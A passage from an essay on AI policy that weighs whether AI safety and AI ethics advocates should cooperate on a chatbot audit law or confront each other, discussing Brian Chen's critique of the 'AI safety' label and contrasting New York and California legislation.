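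The partners can prepare for such cases by listing the questions their agreement doesn't cover and by giving the law an expiry date, say after four years, so that they have to review it. But this also gives companies a chance to quietly block its renewal.

Stix and Maas also warned that an early agreement on one policy can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different one. For example, if the communities spend four years improving chatbot audits, they may never ask whether companies should sell AI companions to children at all.

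### The case for confrontation

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thinks critics of AI's present harms should reject "AI safety" as a shared label. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) responds to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, broadened the term to cover both threats to humanity and harm to vulnerable groups. Chen considered this clever politics and a trap for activists.

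The argument rests on a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a right to safety from "lawless violence". On Murakawa's account, this made state violence look acceptable as long as officials followed the rules. Reformers ended up arguing about procedure while the government modernised its police and filled its prisons. Chen expects "safe AI" to work the same way. Activists who wanted to challenge mass data collection and the weakening of workers would end up checking whether a company had completed its audit.

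That is a serious objection to the chatbot policy, which is an audit, because a company could pass every test and keep collecting intimate conversations. But the parallel with policing is loose, and an audit that reveals what a company rewards in training would give its critics better evidence against the business model than they have now.

Whom the communities confront also matters. New York's campaigners, who kept the industry at a distance, won a stricter law than the one California passed with OpenAI's support. Two states are limited evidence, but they fit Chen's view that compromise with companies weakens the result. They give the two communities no reason to fight each other. Bristow and colleagues are more convincing on that question, since a company can easily exploit a quarrel between its critics.

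Some arguments between the communities are worth having in public. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging, accept that confrontation can expose whose evidence counts as authoritative and how money shapes the debate, and that bridging may sometimes dilute good policy. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter was hostile, but it stated more clearly than the letter that builders are responsible for what they build, a point that a polite joint statement would probably have left out.

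An ethics organisation could sign the chatbot policy and still attack data collection, or the safety community's donors, under its own name. But doing both is harder for a group with only one lobbyist, and legislators who have just passed an audit law may feel they have done enough on AI for the year.
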